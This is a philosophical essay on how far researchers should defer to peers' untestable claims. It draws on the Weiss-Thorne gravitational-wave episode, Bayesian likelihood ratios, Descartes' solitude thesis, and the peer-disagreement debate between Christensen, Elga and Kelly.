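# Whether researchers should defer to peers' unverified claims in hard-to-check domains

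## What it means to defer to a peer on a claim nobody can check

Researchers take much of what they know about their own fields on the word of colleagues. This mostly does little harm, because somebody can test a claim if it matters enough. Deferring becomes a problem when a colleague says that an approach will work, or that it is hopeless, and no test will settle the matter for years. How far to believe such a claim, and how far to act on it, is a question in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers as a group did not start working on disagreement in rigorous detail until the twenty-first century.

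Physics supplies a good case. In 1972 Rainer Weiss of MIT wrote a report on how to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space-time that Einstein's theory predicts. Laser light would track tiny changes in the distance between mirrors in an L-shaped instrument with arms kilometres long. Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, heard about the idea while he was finishing a textbook on gravity. Thorne (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, III*, recalls that he had not yet studied the report or discussed it with Weiss. But the scheme meant measuring movements a trillion times smaller than the wavelength of the light, which seemed ridiculous, so he put a few words into the textbook labelling it "not promising". (In another account, Thorne, in *Our Discovery is the Work of a Thousand Scientists*, gives the wording as "of little experimental interest".)

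Thorne learned more over the next three years. In 1975 he and Weiss, who hardly knew each other, shared a hotel room in Washington and talked until around 4 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Caltech scientists share Nobel Prize in physics for gravitational wave discoveries* (2017). Thorne came to believe in the project, committed his own research group to it, and persuaded Caltech to set up an experimental group alongside Weiss's. The first detection of gravitational waves came on September 14, 2015.

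A third physicist in 1973 would have had to weigh Weiss's word against Thorne's textbook when deciding what to believe and what to work on, 42 years before the answer came. We shouldn't give much weight to the fact that Weiss looks like the obvious person to trust in hindsight, because people don't give Nobel lectures about the ideas that able researchers championed for decades and that came to nothing.

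### Deference, influence and peers

To defer is to adopt a judgment because someone else holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. A physicist who gave up on interferometers because the textbook dismissed them was deferring to its authors and, unknowingly, to a verdict that Thorne had reached before reading the report.

Thorne, by contrast, changed his own mind by hearing the argument out and judging it. Dellsén distinguishes direct from indirect influence in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. Influence is direct when a person comes to believe something just because a peer believes it, and indirect when the peer supplies evidence or an argument and the listener judges it for herself. Direct influence comes in degrees. Someone who raises their estimate of an idea's chances from 10% to 30% purely because a colleague is confident has not deferred outright, but has still been directly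 influenced. The two kinds usually occur together. For example, a listener might follow most of Weiss's reasoning but take his estimates of the noise on trust.

Obedience is different from deference. A junior researcher who runs an experiment because the head of the laboratory asked for it may be doing her job without changing her mind about anything.

A peer is someone working on the same question with roughly equal ability and access to evidence. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, notes that what the parties to a dispute should do depends largely on how well placed each was to judge the question before the dispute began. A patient has good reason to think that a doctor knows more than she does. Peers have no such reason to defer to each other, which is why their case is hard. Real peers seldom match exactly. Thorne was Weiss's equal as a physicist, but in 1972 Weiss had worked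 through the noise sources one by one and Thorne had not, so they were not yet peers on this question.

It also matters what the deference is about. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an essay of practical advice, separates deferring on facts from deferring on importance and values and from deferring on concepts and questions. For someone choosing a line of research, *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests a working division between what is true, what to do and what is worth investigating. With the interferometer these were separate decisions:

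- Could such an instrument detect gravitational waves at all?
- Should a theorist at Caltech spend his group's time on it?
- Should anybody bother to read Weiss's report?

The answers can differ. In 1975 Thorne decided only that the detector had a real possibility of working and that success would probably revolutionise our understanding of the universe. Together, these justified the commitment. A colleague who put the chance of success at one in ten might still have agreed with him about what to do. Deference about what is worth investigating is the easiest to overlook, because it leaves little trace. The person who never opens the report forms no opinion of its contents, and so never collects the evidence that might have corrected her.

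### Three ways a claim can be hard to check

A hard-to-check domain is a field where nobody can establish a claim's truth soon, cheaply or by a test that the parties accept.

Sometimes a claim can be tested, but the result arrives late. Testing Weiss's claim took more than four decades and the work of about 1,200 scientists and engineers, so anyone choosing a thesis topic in the meantime had to do so without the result.

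In other cases a claim can be checked, but doing so takes too much work. To interpret the gravitational waves from a pair of stars or black holes spiralling together, physicists needed accurate predictions of the waves' shape, which they get by adding ever finer corrections to Newton's theory. Thorne estimates that these calculations took many more than 100 person-years of intense work. A physicist who doubts the finished formula could in principle derive it again, but that would take longer than her whole career, so she checks a piece of it at most and trusts the rest.

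The remaining difficulty is that the parties may not agree on a test. *Tools for deferring gracefully* gives the extreme example of when a developing child gains a soul. Its author is sure that a two-year-old has one and a seven-day embryo does not, and would turn to neurologists and embryologists for many of the relevant facts about a four-month fetus. But no measurement those experts could make would settle the question for everyone who disputes it. Milder cases occur in the sciences. Two psychologists may accept all the same experiments and still disagree about which theory of human concepts is best, because one values accuracy and the other values a theory that unifies many findings.

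These obstacles affect trust in different ways. When results take a long time to arrive, a colleague will eventually have a track record, but perhaps too late to be useful. When checking takes a lot of resources, one person can do it on behalf of many. When there is no agreed test, nobody can ever compile a record of who was right, so a reputation for good judgment has to be based on something else.

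### What an assertion is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a peer's word should move a listener. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when one writes it in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1. The rule then reads:

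posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds before she sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.5%. A positive test result occurs 99% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 2% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 50, but the posterior odds after a positive result are only about 1 to 4.

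A colleague's assertion is evidence of the same sort. Suppose a peer asserts 80% of the true claims she considers and 20% of the false ones. Her assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. A listener who started at even odds should now give the claim a probability of 80%. A listener who started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. Out of 100 claims that each have a 10% chance of being true, about 10 are true and she asserts 8 of them, while 90 are false and she asserts 18, so 8 of her 26 assertions are right. A peer can therefore be a good judge in a field where most ideas fail and still be wrong most of the times she says something will work.

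Suppose that nine in ten new approaches fail, and that a senior colleague calls every one hopeless. He will be right 90% of the time, but his verdict provides no evidence about whether a particular approach is sound. He would have said the same either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

This assumes that the listener knows the 80% and 20% figures, which she usually doesn't in a hard-to-check domain. Suppose she thinks her colleague is equally likely to be the 80/20 judge or someone who asserts half of the true claims and half of the false ones. Averaging the probabilities gives a 65% chance that he asserts a true claim and a 35% chance that he asserts a false one. The ratio drops from 4 to about 1.9, and a claim that started at even odds rises to 65%. (Averaging the ratios, 4 and 1, would wrongly give 2.5.) Doubt about a peer's reliability therefore reduces the weight of his word, but the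 ratio falls to 1, where his word has no weight, only if the listener thinks he is no more likely to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false.

### One researcher and a whole field

So far the question has been what one person should believe. A separate question is which habits lead a field to the truth when its members adopt them. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) argue that the two questions can have different answers, because rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one.

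They prove it for certain standards of rationality in a simple model. Researchers in a network repeatedly choose which of several theories to test, and each sees her own results and her neighbours'. A method of choosing counts as good if the chance of testing the best theory approaches certainty as the rounds go on.

Suppose a psychologist in round *n* tests whichever theory has done best so far, except that with probability 1/*n* she tries one at random. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops returning to the neglected theories, and working alone she ends up on the best one. If she and a colleague can see each other's results, they might both explore less, with probability 1/*n*². The sum of these probabilities is finite, so there is a real chance that, after an unlucky start, both abandon the best theory and never go back. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out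 that this habit is not silly, since it amounts to exploring less as other people's evidence accumulates.

In the opposite case, researchers are stubborn. Each has a favourite theory that she tests now and then even when another is ahead, and otherwise she tests the leading theory. A researcher working alone starts with her favourite, never tests a rival and may stay wrong forever. But in a connected community where every theory is at least one researcher's favourite, somebody keeps testing the best theory. Her neighbours see the results and accept it, then their neighbours do, until the whole network accepts it.

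These theorems describe only what happens in the very long run, and don't show how long a field would have to wait. On a stricter standard, a researcher's method must find the best theory however misguided the other researchers are. If every member of a group meets that standard, the group succeeds too, but a group can also succeed when no member meets it. Researchers in the model share results with their neighbours but never opinions, so nobody takes anyone's word for anything. This means individual and group success can differ even without deference, and the theorems leave open how much worse deference makes things.

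Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept the logic of the independence thesis but doubt half of its application. They are not surprised that rational people can form an irrational group. They are much more suspicious of the claim that real groups succeed because of their irrational members, since it would be quite a coincidence if people's errors systematically helped everyone else. They argue that it is better to look for a reason why the helpful behaviour made sense to the person doing it.

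Part of the reason may be the difference between belief and action. Suppose twenty researchers all accept a respected peer's judgment that approach A has an 80% chance of being right and approach B has a 20% chance. If all twenty work on A as a result, nobody will find out whether B is right. One of them could share the group's belief exactly and still sensibly work on B, where her effort adds more. Deferring to the peer conflicts more with exploring B when people won't work on what they don't believe in, as is often the case.

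The debate over peers' claims includes four positions, two of which mainly concern what an individual should do. The solitude thesis, whose classic source is Descartes, is that an inquirer does best by giving no weight to peers' claims. Philosophers such as Linda Zagzebski instead treat a peer's word as evidence, arguing that anyone who trusts her own faculties has no consistent reason to distrust equally good ones in somebody else. The other two positions concern the group. Dellsén wants experts to form and report independent verdicts, reached before adjusting for what others think, as a doctor does when giving a second opinion. The limited information thesis, which Kevin Zollman's models support, is that a community sometimes finds the truth more reliably when its members see fewer of each other's results.

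## Descartes' case for inquiring alone

The French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes gave his reasons for working alone in the *Discourse on the Method of Rightly Conducting One's Reason* (1637). He had attended one of the most celebrated schools in Europe and left feeling he had mainly discovered his own ignorance. Philosophy troubled him most because distinguished people had worked on it for ages and still disputed every point. At most one of the conflicting opinions on a question could be true, so he decided to treat whatever was merely probable as "well-nigh false".

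Much of Descartes' case depends on his standard of accepting only certainties. Under Bayes' rule, an assertion with a finite likelihood ratio can raise the odds of an uncertain claim but cannot make it certain. Someone who holds this standard therefore has little use for a colleague's word, however good the colleague's judgment is. The standard may suit someone who hopes to lay the foundations of all knowledge, as Descartes did. But a researcher choosing between an approach with a 10% chance of working and one with a 30% chance would have to call both false, and would lose her reason for preferring the second.

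### One architect and many opinions

In the winter of 1619 Descartes was returning to the army in Germany when the weather stopped him. He spent his days alone in a heated room, where it struck him that works by one master tend to be better than works by several. A building by a single architect is usually more elegant than one that several people have patched together from old walls. Towns that grew from villages have crooked streets, while an engineer with an empty plain can lay out regular ones. Sparta flourished, Descartes thought, because one man devised its laws and they all served one end.

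He then applied the idea to "the sciences contained in books", or at least those that offer probable reasoning without demonstrations. These had grown out of many people's opinions, so he thought they were further from the truth than the simple inferences a sensible person makes about things he has experienced. He was criticising what are now called hard-to-check domains and exempting fields like mathematics, where people could prove their results.

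The analogy is flawed because unity and truth are different virtues. Descartes concedes that many of Sparta's laws were very strange and even contrary to good morals, so by his own account a single author can produce something both unified and bad. In the next paragraph he also praises work that nobody designed. He writes that mountain roads become smooth through use until it is better to follow them than to climb straight over the rocks, and that custom corrects faults in a state that no planner could have foreseen. He uses this to argue against reforming governments, and he says that a private person shouldn't try to reform the whole body of the sciences either. But criticism may improve a theory in the same way that use improves a road.

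Descartes' remark about majorities is more convincing. In Ian Johnston's translation, he calls a plurality of voices "not a proof worth anything" for truths that are hard to discover, since one person is far more likely to find such a truth than an entire people. He also argued that the same child would grow up with different opinions among the French than among the Chinese, which suggested to him that custom and example persuade people more than knowledge does. If so, a thousand people who agree because they had the same upbringing may provide little more evidence than one of them.

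Descartes says he would have been content to follow a teacher if he had had only one, or had never learned how much scholars disagree. But he found that philosophers had defended every absurdity imaginable, and he could find nobody whose opinions deserved to be preferred, so he was "constrained, as it were" to use his own reason.

This argument depends on the inquirer being unable to tell whom to trust, and it works in a limited range of cases. Suppose two colleagues each judge 80% of claims correctly, whether the claim is true or false. If one affirms a claim and the other denies it, their likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 multiply to 1, so a listener's odds don't change. If three such colleagues affirm it and one denies it, the combined ratio is 16, provided that each judged independently. Disagreement among the learned is therefore uninformative only when the two sides balance, or when the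 larger side got its opinion from a common source.

### Critics and pupils

Before publishing the *Discourse*, Descartes finished a treatise on physics but withheld it after authorities he respected condemned Galileo's doctrine. In Part Six, he argues that publishing his principles wouldn't bring him useful criticism. He says his critics had rarely raised anything he had overlooked, unless it was far from the subject, and that they had seemed to him either less rigorous or less fair than he was. He had also never seen the formal disputations of the schools uncover an unknown truth. He thought this was because each side was trying to win, and long practice as an advocate doesn't make someone a better judge.

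The point about disputations is good whoever makes it. The point about critics is weaker, because Descartes was judging objections to his own work. He would have described his experience the same way whether his critics had nothing to offer or he couldn't recognise a good objection. In Part One he admits how easily people are deluded about themselves.

Descartes' physics gives some reason to worry about inquiring alone. He thought the heart moved because its heat made the blood expand, whereas the heart is a muscle that squeezes the blood out. He also believed that light was a pressure passing through tiny globules of matter. According to *Conversation with Burman* (2012), an English edition of notes that a young visitor took in 1648, Descartes knew that people rejected this account of light but predicted that in 150 years they would see it was true. Physicists had not accepted it by 1798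 and still don't. These two errors show that he could be completely confident, dismiss his peers' doubts and be mistaken, though solitude may not have caused them, since many of his contemporaries shared mistaken views with one another.

Descartes' better argument is about learning. He had often explained his opinions to very acute people who seemed to understand them, but when they repeated them, they changed them so much that he no longer recognised them. He thought nobody can grasp an idea as well by learning it from someone else as by discovering it himself. He compared Aristotle's followers to ivy, which never climbs higher than the tree that supports it. He also thought that if someone had taught him in his youth all the truths he later worked out, he might never have acquired the habit of finding new ones.

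Descartes made a similar point to Burman about mathematics. People can memorise its history and terms, but they develop their intellect only by doing it. But he added that a student won't get far in algebra without a teacher, unless the student follows Descartes' own *Geometry*.

All this is a reason to work through a peer's idea instead of just adopting it, but it is little indication of how probable the idea is in the meantime. A student who can't yet reproduce a proof understands it less well than its author, but may still have excellent grounds for believing the theorem.

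### Who should work alone, and on what

Descartes thought that most people should not follow his example of stripping away all their beliefs, because they belong to one of two groups. Some overrate their own powers and judge too hastily, and if they left the common road they would stay lost for life. Others have the sense or modesty to see that somebody else is better at telling truth from falsehood, and they ought to defer to that person's opinions.

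A reader has no obvious way to find out whether he belongs to the hasty group. Descartes opens the *Discourse* by saying that everyone thinks he has plenty of good sense. Burman objected that many obtuse men wish for quicker minds. Descartes agreed that people admit to a poor memory or a slow intelligence, but said that everyone thinks his own judgment is as good as anyone's. If he is right, the people who most need his warning are unlikely to apply it to themselves.

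He also separated belief from conduct, letting probability guide his actions though he had excluded it from his beliefs. He still had to live while he examined his opinions, so in Part Three he adopted a few provisional rules. One was to follow the most moderate opinions of the most judicious people around him, which he meant to learn more from what they did than from what they said. Another was to act firmly on the most probable opinion when he couldn't establish the truth, as a traveller lost in a forest does best to keep walking in one direction.

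Descartes later told Burman that he disliked writing on ethics and had included the rules because people like the Schoolmen, the university followers of Aristotle, would otherwise have accused him of having no religion. That casts some doubt on his attachment to the rules, but they address a real practical problem, since a researcher who has suspended judgment about every approach must still choose what to work on. If everyone in a field followed the rule about judicious people, though, unpopular approaches would go untried, a drawback Descartes doesn't discuss.

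Descartes made a further exception for experiments. He needed so many that neither his own hands nor a thousand times his income would have been enough. He first planned to publish what he knew and invite others to add their experiments, so that by joining "the lives and labours of many" they would all get further than anyone could alone, but he later changed his mind. He thought volunteers promised more than they did and expected explanations and compliments in return, so he preferred to pay artisans, who would do as he asked. He also thought that people who had already done experiments described them badly or saw in the results only what suited their principles. Some of their reports might be useful, but he judged that finding them would take more time than they were worth.

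This last argument is more moderate than the others, since Descartes grants that peers' reports contain information and claims only that sorting them takes too much time. That could be true in only some fields, and it would become less true as people learned to report their experiments better. By the end of the book, Descartes was telling the public that his work was held back because it needed experiments he couldn't do without help, and he was asking readers to send objections to his publisher.

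### The solitude thesis

Trisokkas gives the most radical reading of these texts in *Descartes' Solitude Thesis*. In his version of the solitude thesis, communication between peers has no value for finding the truth. This goes further than the limited information thesis, which leaves room for some sharing. It also goes further than the advice to judge other people's claims by one's own reason, because the solitary inquirer doesn't consider them at all.

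Trisokkas attributes the thesis to Descartes only for metaphysics, the inquiry by pure reason into the fundamental structure of reality. He accepts that Descartes wanted other people's observations in the empirical sciences. On his account, three beliefs make solitude reasonable in metaphysics:

- Every inquirer has the same complete power of reason.
- There is one truth about each question, and whoever finds it knows as much about it as anyone can.
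- Anyone who applies reason in the right order, from the simplest matters to the most complex, can find the whole of that truth.

Some of Descartes' best evidence for inquiring alone comes from *The Search for Truth*, an unfinished dialogue published after his death. Its characters are Epistemon, who knows everything the schools teach; Polyander, who has never studied; and Eudoxus, who speaks for Descartes. Epistemon compares the intellect to an excellent painter who has to finish a bad picture that others began. Eudoxus answers that the painter would do far better to wipe the canvas clean and start again. He expects Polyander to reach the truths of metaphysics by common sense, once someone has set him on the right course. Eudoxus grants that nobody lives long enough to experience everything in nature firsthand, and he limits his claim to what reason can discover by itself.

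In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) Descartes tried to carry out such an inquiry. He begins by setting aside his opinions, finds that he cannot doubt his own existence while he is thinking, and then argues for the existence of God. When he meets a difficulty, he examines his own mind more closely. His test of truth is also personal, since he accepts whatever he himself perceives very clearly and distinctly. Trisokkas points out that no other thinker contributes a step to the argument.

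Trisokkas is less convincing when he uses Part Six of the *Discourse*. He quotes Descartes' remark that nobody else could extend his work as well as he could, and adds in brackets that the work is metaphysics. But Descartes was explaining why he wouldn't publish the principles of his physics. Trisokkas also treats Descartes' complaint about other people's badly reported observations as evidence about metaphysics, when it concerns experiments. His reading is partly defensible because Descartes didn't fully separate the two subjects. He thought he could derive the first principles of physics from God and from truths naturally present in the mind. Still, if the complaints about critics and reports apply to physics, the division between solitary metaphysics and cooperative science doesn't quite match the text.

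The three beliefs don't establish the thesis either, and Trisokkas doesn't claim they do. If everyone has equal reason, a peer who reaches a different answer is as likely to be right as I am. Descartes' own example is a child who adds up some numbers by the rules and then knows everything anyone can know about the sum. Suppose two children each get a long sum right 90% of the time, and when both are wrong, their totals match one time in ten. If their totals match, the first child's chance of being right rises from 90% to 99.9%. If they differ, it falls to about 48%. Either child could have found the answer alone, but each learns something important from the other's result. An inquirer would have no need of peers only if she could be sure she had applied the method without a mistake.

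Trisokkas also reports Descartes' claim that peers do harm by bringing in foreign aims and needless complications that destroy a theory's unity. This can easily happen to someone with a half-formed idea, and it is a sensible reason to put off listening to peers, though not to avoid it altogether.

### The objections to the *Meditations*

Descartes' behaviour in 1640 and 1641 seems to contradict the solitude thesis. Ariew and Nolan (2016) recount in *Objections and Replies* that he circulated the *Meditations* before publication so that he could publish scholars' comments and his answers in the same volume. His friend Marin Mersenne was at first supposed to show it to three or four trusted theologians, whose approval would help Descartes win the protection of the Sorbonne, the theology faculty in Paris. The project grew, and the first edition contained six sets of objections, including those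 by Thomas Hobbes, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Gassendi. The second edition added a seventh.

Trisokkas puts Descartes' requests for criticism down to courtesy. He notes that in another letter Descartes professes to want his mistakes corrected, then says that nobody has found anything untrue in his writings. But the private letters in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013) don't sound courteous. Descartes told Mersenne that Hobbes's errors weren't worth the time to chase down, and that Gassendi lacked common sense and couldn't argue rationally. In the same months he asked for many objections, "the strongest they can find", and worried that the objections would be too feeble.

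Descartes seems to have wanted objections for reasons other than finding out whether he was right. He expected to answer every difficulty completely, and he thought strong objections would make the truth stand out better. In March 1641 he sent Mersenne some changes prompted by Arnauld, explaining that he wanted people to see he had "deferred to his judgement", so that other critics would state their reasons openly and be less stubborn if they had none. One change made clear that his discussion of error didn't cover sin. Others explained what he meant by calling God the cause of himself. In making these changes, Descartes adjusted how he presented his views without giving up any conclusion.

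Descartes did not defer to Arnauld in the sense used here. He read the objections, judged them and revised the text, so Arnauld's influence was indirect. The episode is compatible with the view that peers contributed nothing to Descartes' discoveries, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that communicating with them had no value, because Arnauld helped him say more exactly what he meant.

Arnauld also raised a problem that philosophers still debate. Descartes relies on clear and distinct perceptions to prove that God exists, and then relies on God to guarantee that such perceptions are true, which looks circular. When Burman raised the same worry in 1648, Descartes replied that nobody can be deceived about an axiom while attending to it. Descartes had his answers to the objections printed as "Replies" and not "Solutions", leaving readers to judge whether they solved anything. Whether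 or not his answer about circularity works, readers of the *Meditations* benefit from having both it and the objection, so criticism can help a community even when the author learns little from it.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

Descartes' remark about majorities conflates finding an answer with judging which answer is right. Suppose that 50 people work separately on a hard problem and each has a 5% chance of solving it. The chance that they all fail is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. On average, however, only two or three will have the right answer, and the chance that a majority will have it is less than one in a billion billion. If those who fail share a received opinion, a vote will pick that opinion.

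Descartes was therefore right that a majority is a poor guide to truths of this kind, and that some individual is far more likely to find one than a whole people is to arrive at it together. But it doesn't follow that any particular person should work without the others. There is a 92% chance that somebody in the group will succeed, but only a 5% chance that a given lone inquirer will. The argument for solitude depends on confusing these two probabilities.

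The group benefits only if it can tell who succeeded, which is possible when a solution is easy for the other 49 to check. If nobody can check it, the group has no obvious way to choose among 50 confident people, and picking one at random gives the same 5% chance of being right as working alone. Suppose members accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On average, 2 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones will pass, so about 17% of the accepted answers will be right. With a check that accepts 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the figure rises to about 84%.

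A solitary inquirer faces the same difficulty, because she also has to know whether she is one of the 5%. Descartes believed he could tell, because he would perceive a truth so clearly that he couldn't doubt it. But if that test were reliable, other people could use it too. Descartes describes almost all the principles of his physics as so evident that one need only understand them to accept them, yet in the same sentence he predicts that publishing them would provoke opposition that would often distract him from his main work. If able people understand a principle and still reject it, then either it is less evident than its author thinks or what feels evident varies from person to person. In both cases, the feeling that a principle is evident isn't enough to show who has found the answer.

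### Locke, Kant and Reid

Later philosophers kept the ideal of thinking for oneself without going as far as the solitude thesis. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke wrote that people might as well hope to see with other men's eyes as to know by other men's understandings. He held that adopting someone else's opinion adds nothing to a person's knowledge, even if the opinion is true. But he accepted that witnesses can make a matter of fact probable, depending partly on their number, integrity and skill. He was much more suspicious of relying on other people's opinions, which is closer to what a researcher does when she takes a peer's word that an approach is hopeless.

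In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant blamed laziness and cowardice for people's failure to use their understanding without someone else's guidance. His remedy was public argument, in which scholars are free to address the whole reading world. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he paired the rule of thinking for oneself with another rule, to think from the standpoint of everyone else. Kant thought people should reach their own judgments but need others to test them against.

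The classic defence of trust came from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he compares trust in what people tell us with trust in our senses. Nobody proves that her eyes are reliable before using them, and Reid thought that people start believing one another in the same way. He called this disposition the principle of credulity and argued that it is innate. If people learned to trust through reasoning and experience, he argued, their trust would grow as their reason and experience grew, but it is strongest in small children, and adults learn to limit it. The teaching page *T. Reid's argument* quotes part of this argument.

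In *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, Diller turns this into a rule of accepting what others assert unless something overrides it. People learn from experience what should override it, and because they don't all learn the same things, two listeners can respond differently to the same assertion.

Reid's account fits even Descartes' starting point. Discussing the First Meditation, Descartes told Burman that he had heard everything he had accepted from parents, teachers and others, apart from what he had seen for himself. He could decide to doubt all of it, but he did so in a language he had learned from other people.

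Children trust by nature, but this doesn't show that researchers should, because a researcher may wait much longer to find out that a claim is false. A child who believes a false story about the neighbour's dog can soon check it against the dog's behaviour. Experience teaches her whom to believe and on what subjects, which makes her initial trust fairly safe. A young physicist who heard in 1973 that interferometers weren't promising would have waited decades to learn that this was wrong. Under Reid's rule, she would also have had to believe Weiss, who thought the opposite.

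## The case for treating a peer's word as evidence

The American philosopher John Hardwig based his defence of trust on how researchers work, rather than on human nature as Reid did. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

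### A measurement with 99 authors

Hardwig's main example is an experiment on charmed particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, one of the physicists, described the work to him. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took some 50 physicists about another 50 person-years. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charm. The three-and-a-half-page article had 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

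None of the 99 experimentalists could have checked the whole result, even with more time. They weren't equipped to revise the theory if the result required it, most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Bugg also expected another team to produce a considerably better measurement within three years, so anyone who tried to repeat the work alone would have finished long after it was obsolete.

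When no one person has all the evidence for a result, Hardwig argues that either a person can know it is true without having the evidence, or only the group knows it. Otherwise nobody knows it, and much of modern science isn't knowledge. In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that a scientist who relies on a colleague depends on the colleague's character as well as her skill. The colleague has to be honest and careful, and to know the limits of her own competence.

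This is a strong argument against working alone in an empirical science, but a weaker one for believing a colleague who says that an untried approach is hopeless. Bugg's colleagues trusted each other's reports of work done by methods they all accepted, and another team was likely to measure the same thing soon. In a footnote, Hardwig says that his claim that experts are less likely to be mistaken applies only to questions that sustained inquiry is effective at settling. In a hard-to-check domain, people may disagree about whether anyone's inquiry has been effective. Hardwig also says that bias or bad faith matters less among peers than between experts and laymen, because biased peers "will be found out", but this may take decades if the tests take that long.

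Hardwig didn't think that an expert's word was evidence for what she asserts. He argued that when a layman discovers that an expert has evidence for a claim, the case for that claim is no stronger than before. This is true of the total evidence in the world, but the layman has only part of it. Because he lacks the expert's evidence, her assertion can have a likelihood ratio well above 1 for him. Someone who has already seen and understood that evidence learns much less from hearing her conclusion. Hardwig's worry is a good reason not to count an assertion and the evidence behind it as two separate pieces of support.

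### From trusting oneself to trusting others

Richard Foley and Linda Zagzebski argue that refusing to trust other people is inconsistent as well as impractical. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Foley starts from the fact that people have to trust their own faculties without proof, as Reid did. A person gets many of her beliefs and most of her concepts from other people, whose faculties work much as hers do. So if she gives her own opinions some credit without proof, she should give theirs some too.

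Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), puts more weight on conscientiousness. A person who asks why she trusts her own judgment will find that she has certain abilities and tries hard to use them to reach the truth. If she sees the same qualities in a colleague, she has the same reason to trust the colleague.

Foley and Zagzebski differ about how much a colleague's opinion counts when a researcher already holds a conflicting one. Foley thinks the colleague's opinion then loses its initial credit, unless the researcher has some reason to think the colleague is better placed to judge. Zagzebski doesn't give a person's own opinion this priority. She thinks people should go with whatever they trust most after reflecting conscientiously. Foley's argument therefore supports believing peers mainly on questions the researcher hasn't yet formed a view about, whereas Zagzebski's can also be a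 reason to give up a view.

Consistency can justify a researcher in trusting a peer only as much as she trusts herself, which may not be much. If she thinks she judges 55% of untested approaches correctly, she should expect about the same of an equally able peer. The peer's word then has a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or about 1.2, so it raises her confidence in a claim from 50% to only 55%. People who trust their eyesight and arithmetic almost completely may still have good reason not to trust anyone's predictions, including their own, about which research programme will succeed in 20 years.

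The argument also doesn't remove the asymmetry between trusting oneself and trusting a colleague. A researcher has to use her own faculties, but she can choose whom to listen to, so it isn't obviously inconsistent for her to ask for evidence of a colleague's competence when she has never asked for evidence of her own. She often has such evidence from the colleague's other work, but then her trust is based on that work more than on consistency.

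### When two peers disagree

The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga are the best-known defenders of conciliation, the view that people should move towards a peer's opinion when they find that the peer disagrees. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), Christensen imagines that he and four friends are splitting a restaurant bill. He works out in his head that each share is $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should become much less confident in $43, and about as confident in $45. He can't argue that the friend must have slipped because the answer is $43, since that assumes the calculation in dispute is correct.

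Elga proposed a rule called the Equal Weight View in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before hearing a peer's answer, a person can estimate her chance of being right if the two of them disagree. Because the other person is a peer, she should think each of them is equally likely to be right. If they do disagree, she should keep that estimate unless something about the circumstances of the disagreement changes it.

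Elga has a good argument against favouring your own judgement over a peer's. Suppose two peers disagree about ten approaches that nobody can test, and one of them decides each time that she is probably right. She could then conclude from these verdicts that she has a better record than her colleague, though she has checked nothing. In a hard-to-check domain, she could go on making this mistake for her whole career, because she wouldn't get the frequent results that would make it obvious.

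In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly argues that a reasonable opinion depends on the original evidence as well as on what the peers believe. Suppose two researchers have the same data, which support giving a claim a 20% chance, but one says 20% and the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both will say 50%, which leaves out the original evidence. The two opinions offset each other, but the data still count against the claim, so Kelly thinks both researchers should end up below 50%. The one who read the data correctly would then move less than the other.

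Kelly also asks what happens when both peers misread the data in the same direction. If both say 80%, splitting the difference leaves them at 80%, and he thinks it is absurd that this should make their opinion reasonable. Christensen answers that conciliation is only a way of responding to disagreement. Someone can respond to a disagreement perfectly well and still be unreasonable because of an earlier mistake.

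When neither side can be proved right, the Equal Weight View gives definite guidance. Both researchers should move to about the middle and stay there until they find a reason to favour one of them that doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning. On Kelly's view, the one who judged the evidence better should move less, but each probably thinks she is that one. Kelly can fairly reply that people don't always know whether they are being reasonable, but his view gives researchers little practical guidance beyond a reason to go back over the evidence. That is still useful when there is an argument to go over. When the dispute is between two hunches, there may be nothing more to inspect, and conciliation looks better. The two views' recommendations also become more similar as more peers give their opinions, since Kelly accepts that enough independent opinions can outweigh one person's reading of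 the data.

A field that conciliated might end up with everyone near 50% confidence and nobody willing to defend an approach, although a researcher can argue for a view she doesn't fully believe. Elga limits how far his rule applies to messy disputes. He describes two people who disagree about abortion and many related questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these, so neither regards the other as a peer on this subject, and the rule doesn't require them to meet in the middle. Researchers from rival schools are often in the same position. If they follow Elga's reasoning, they might conciliate with members of their own school and hardly at all with the rival school.

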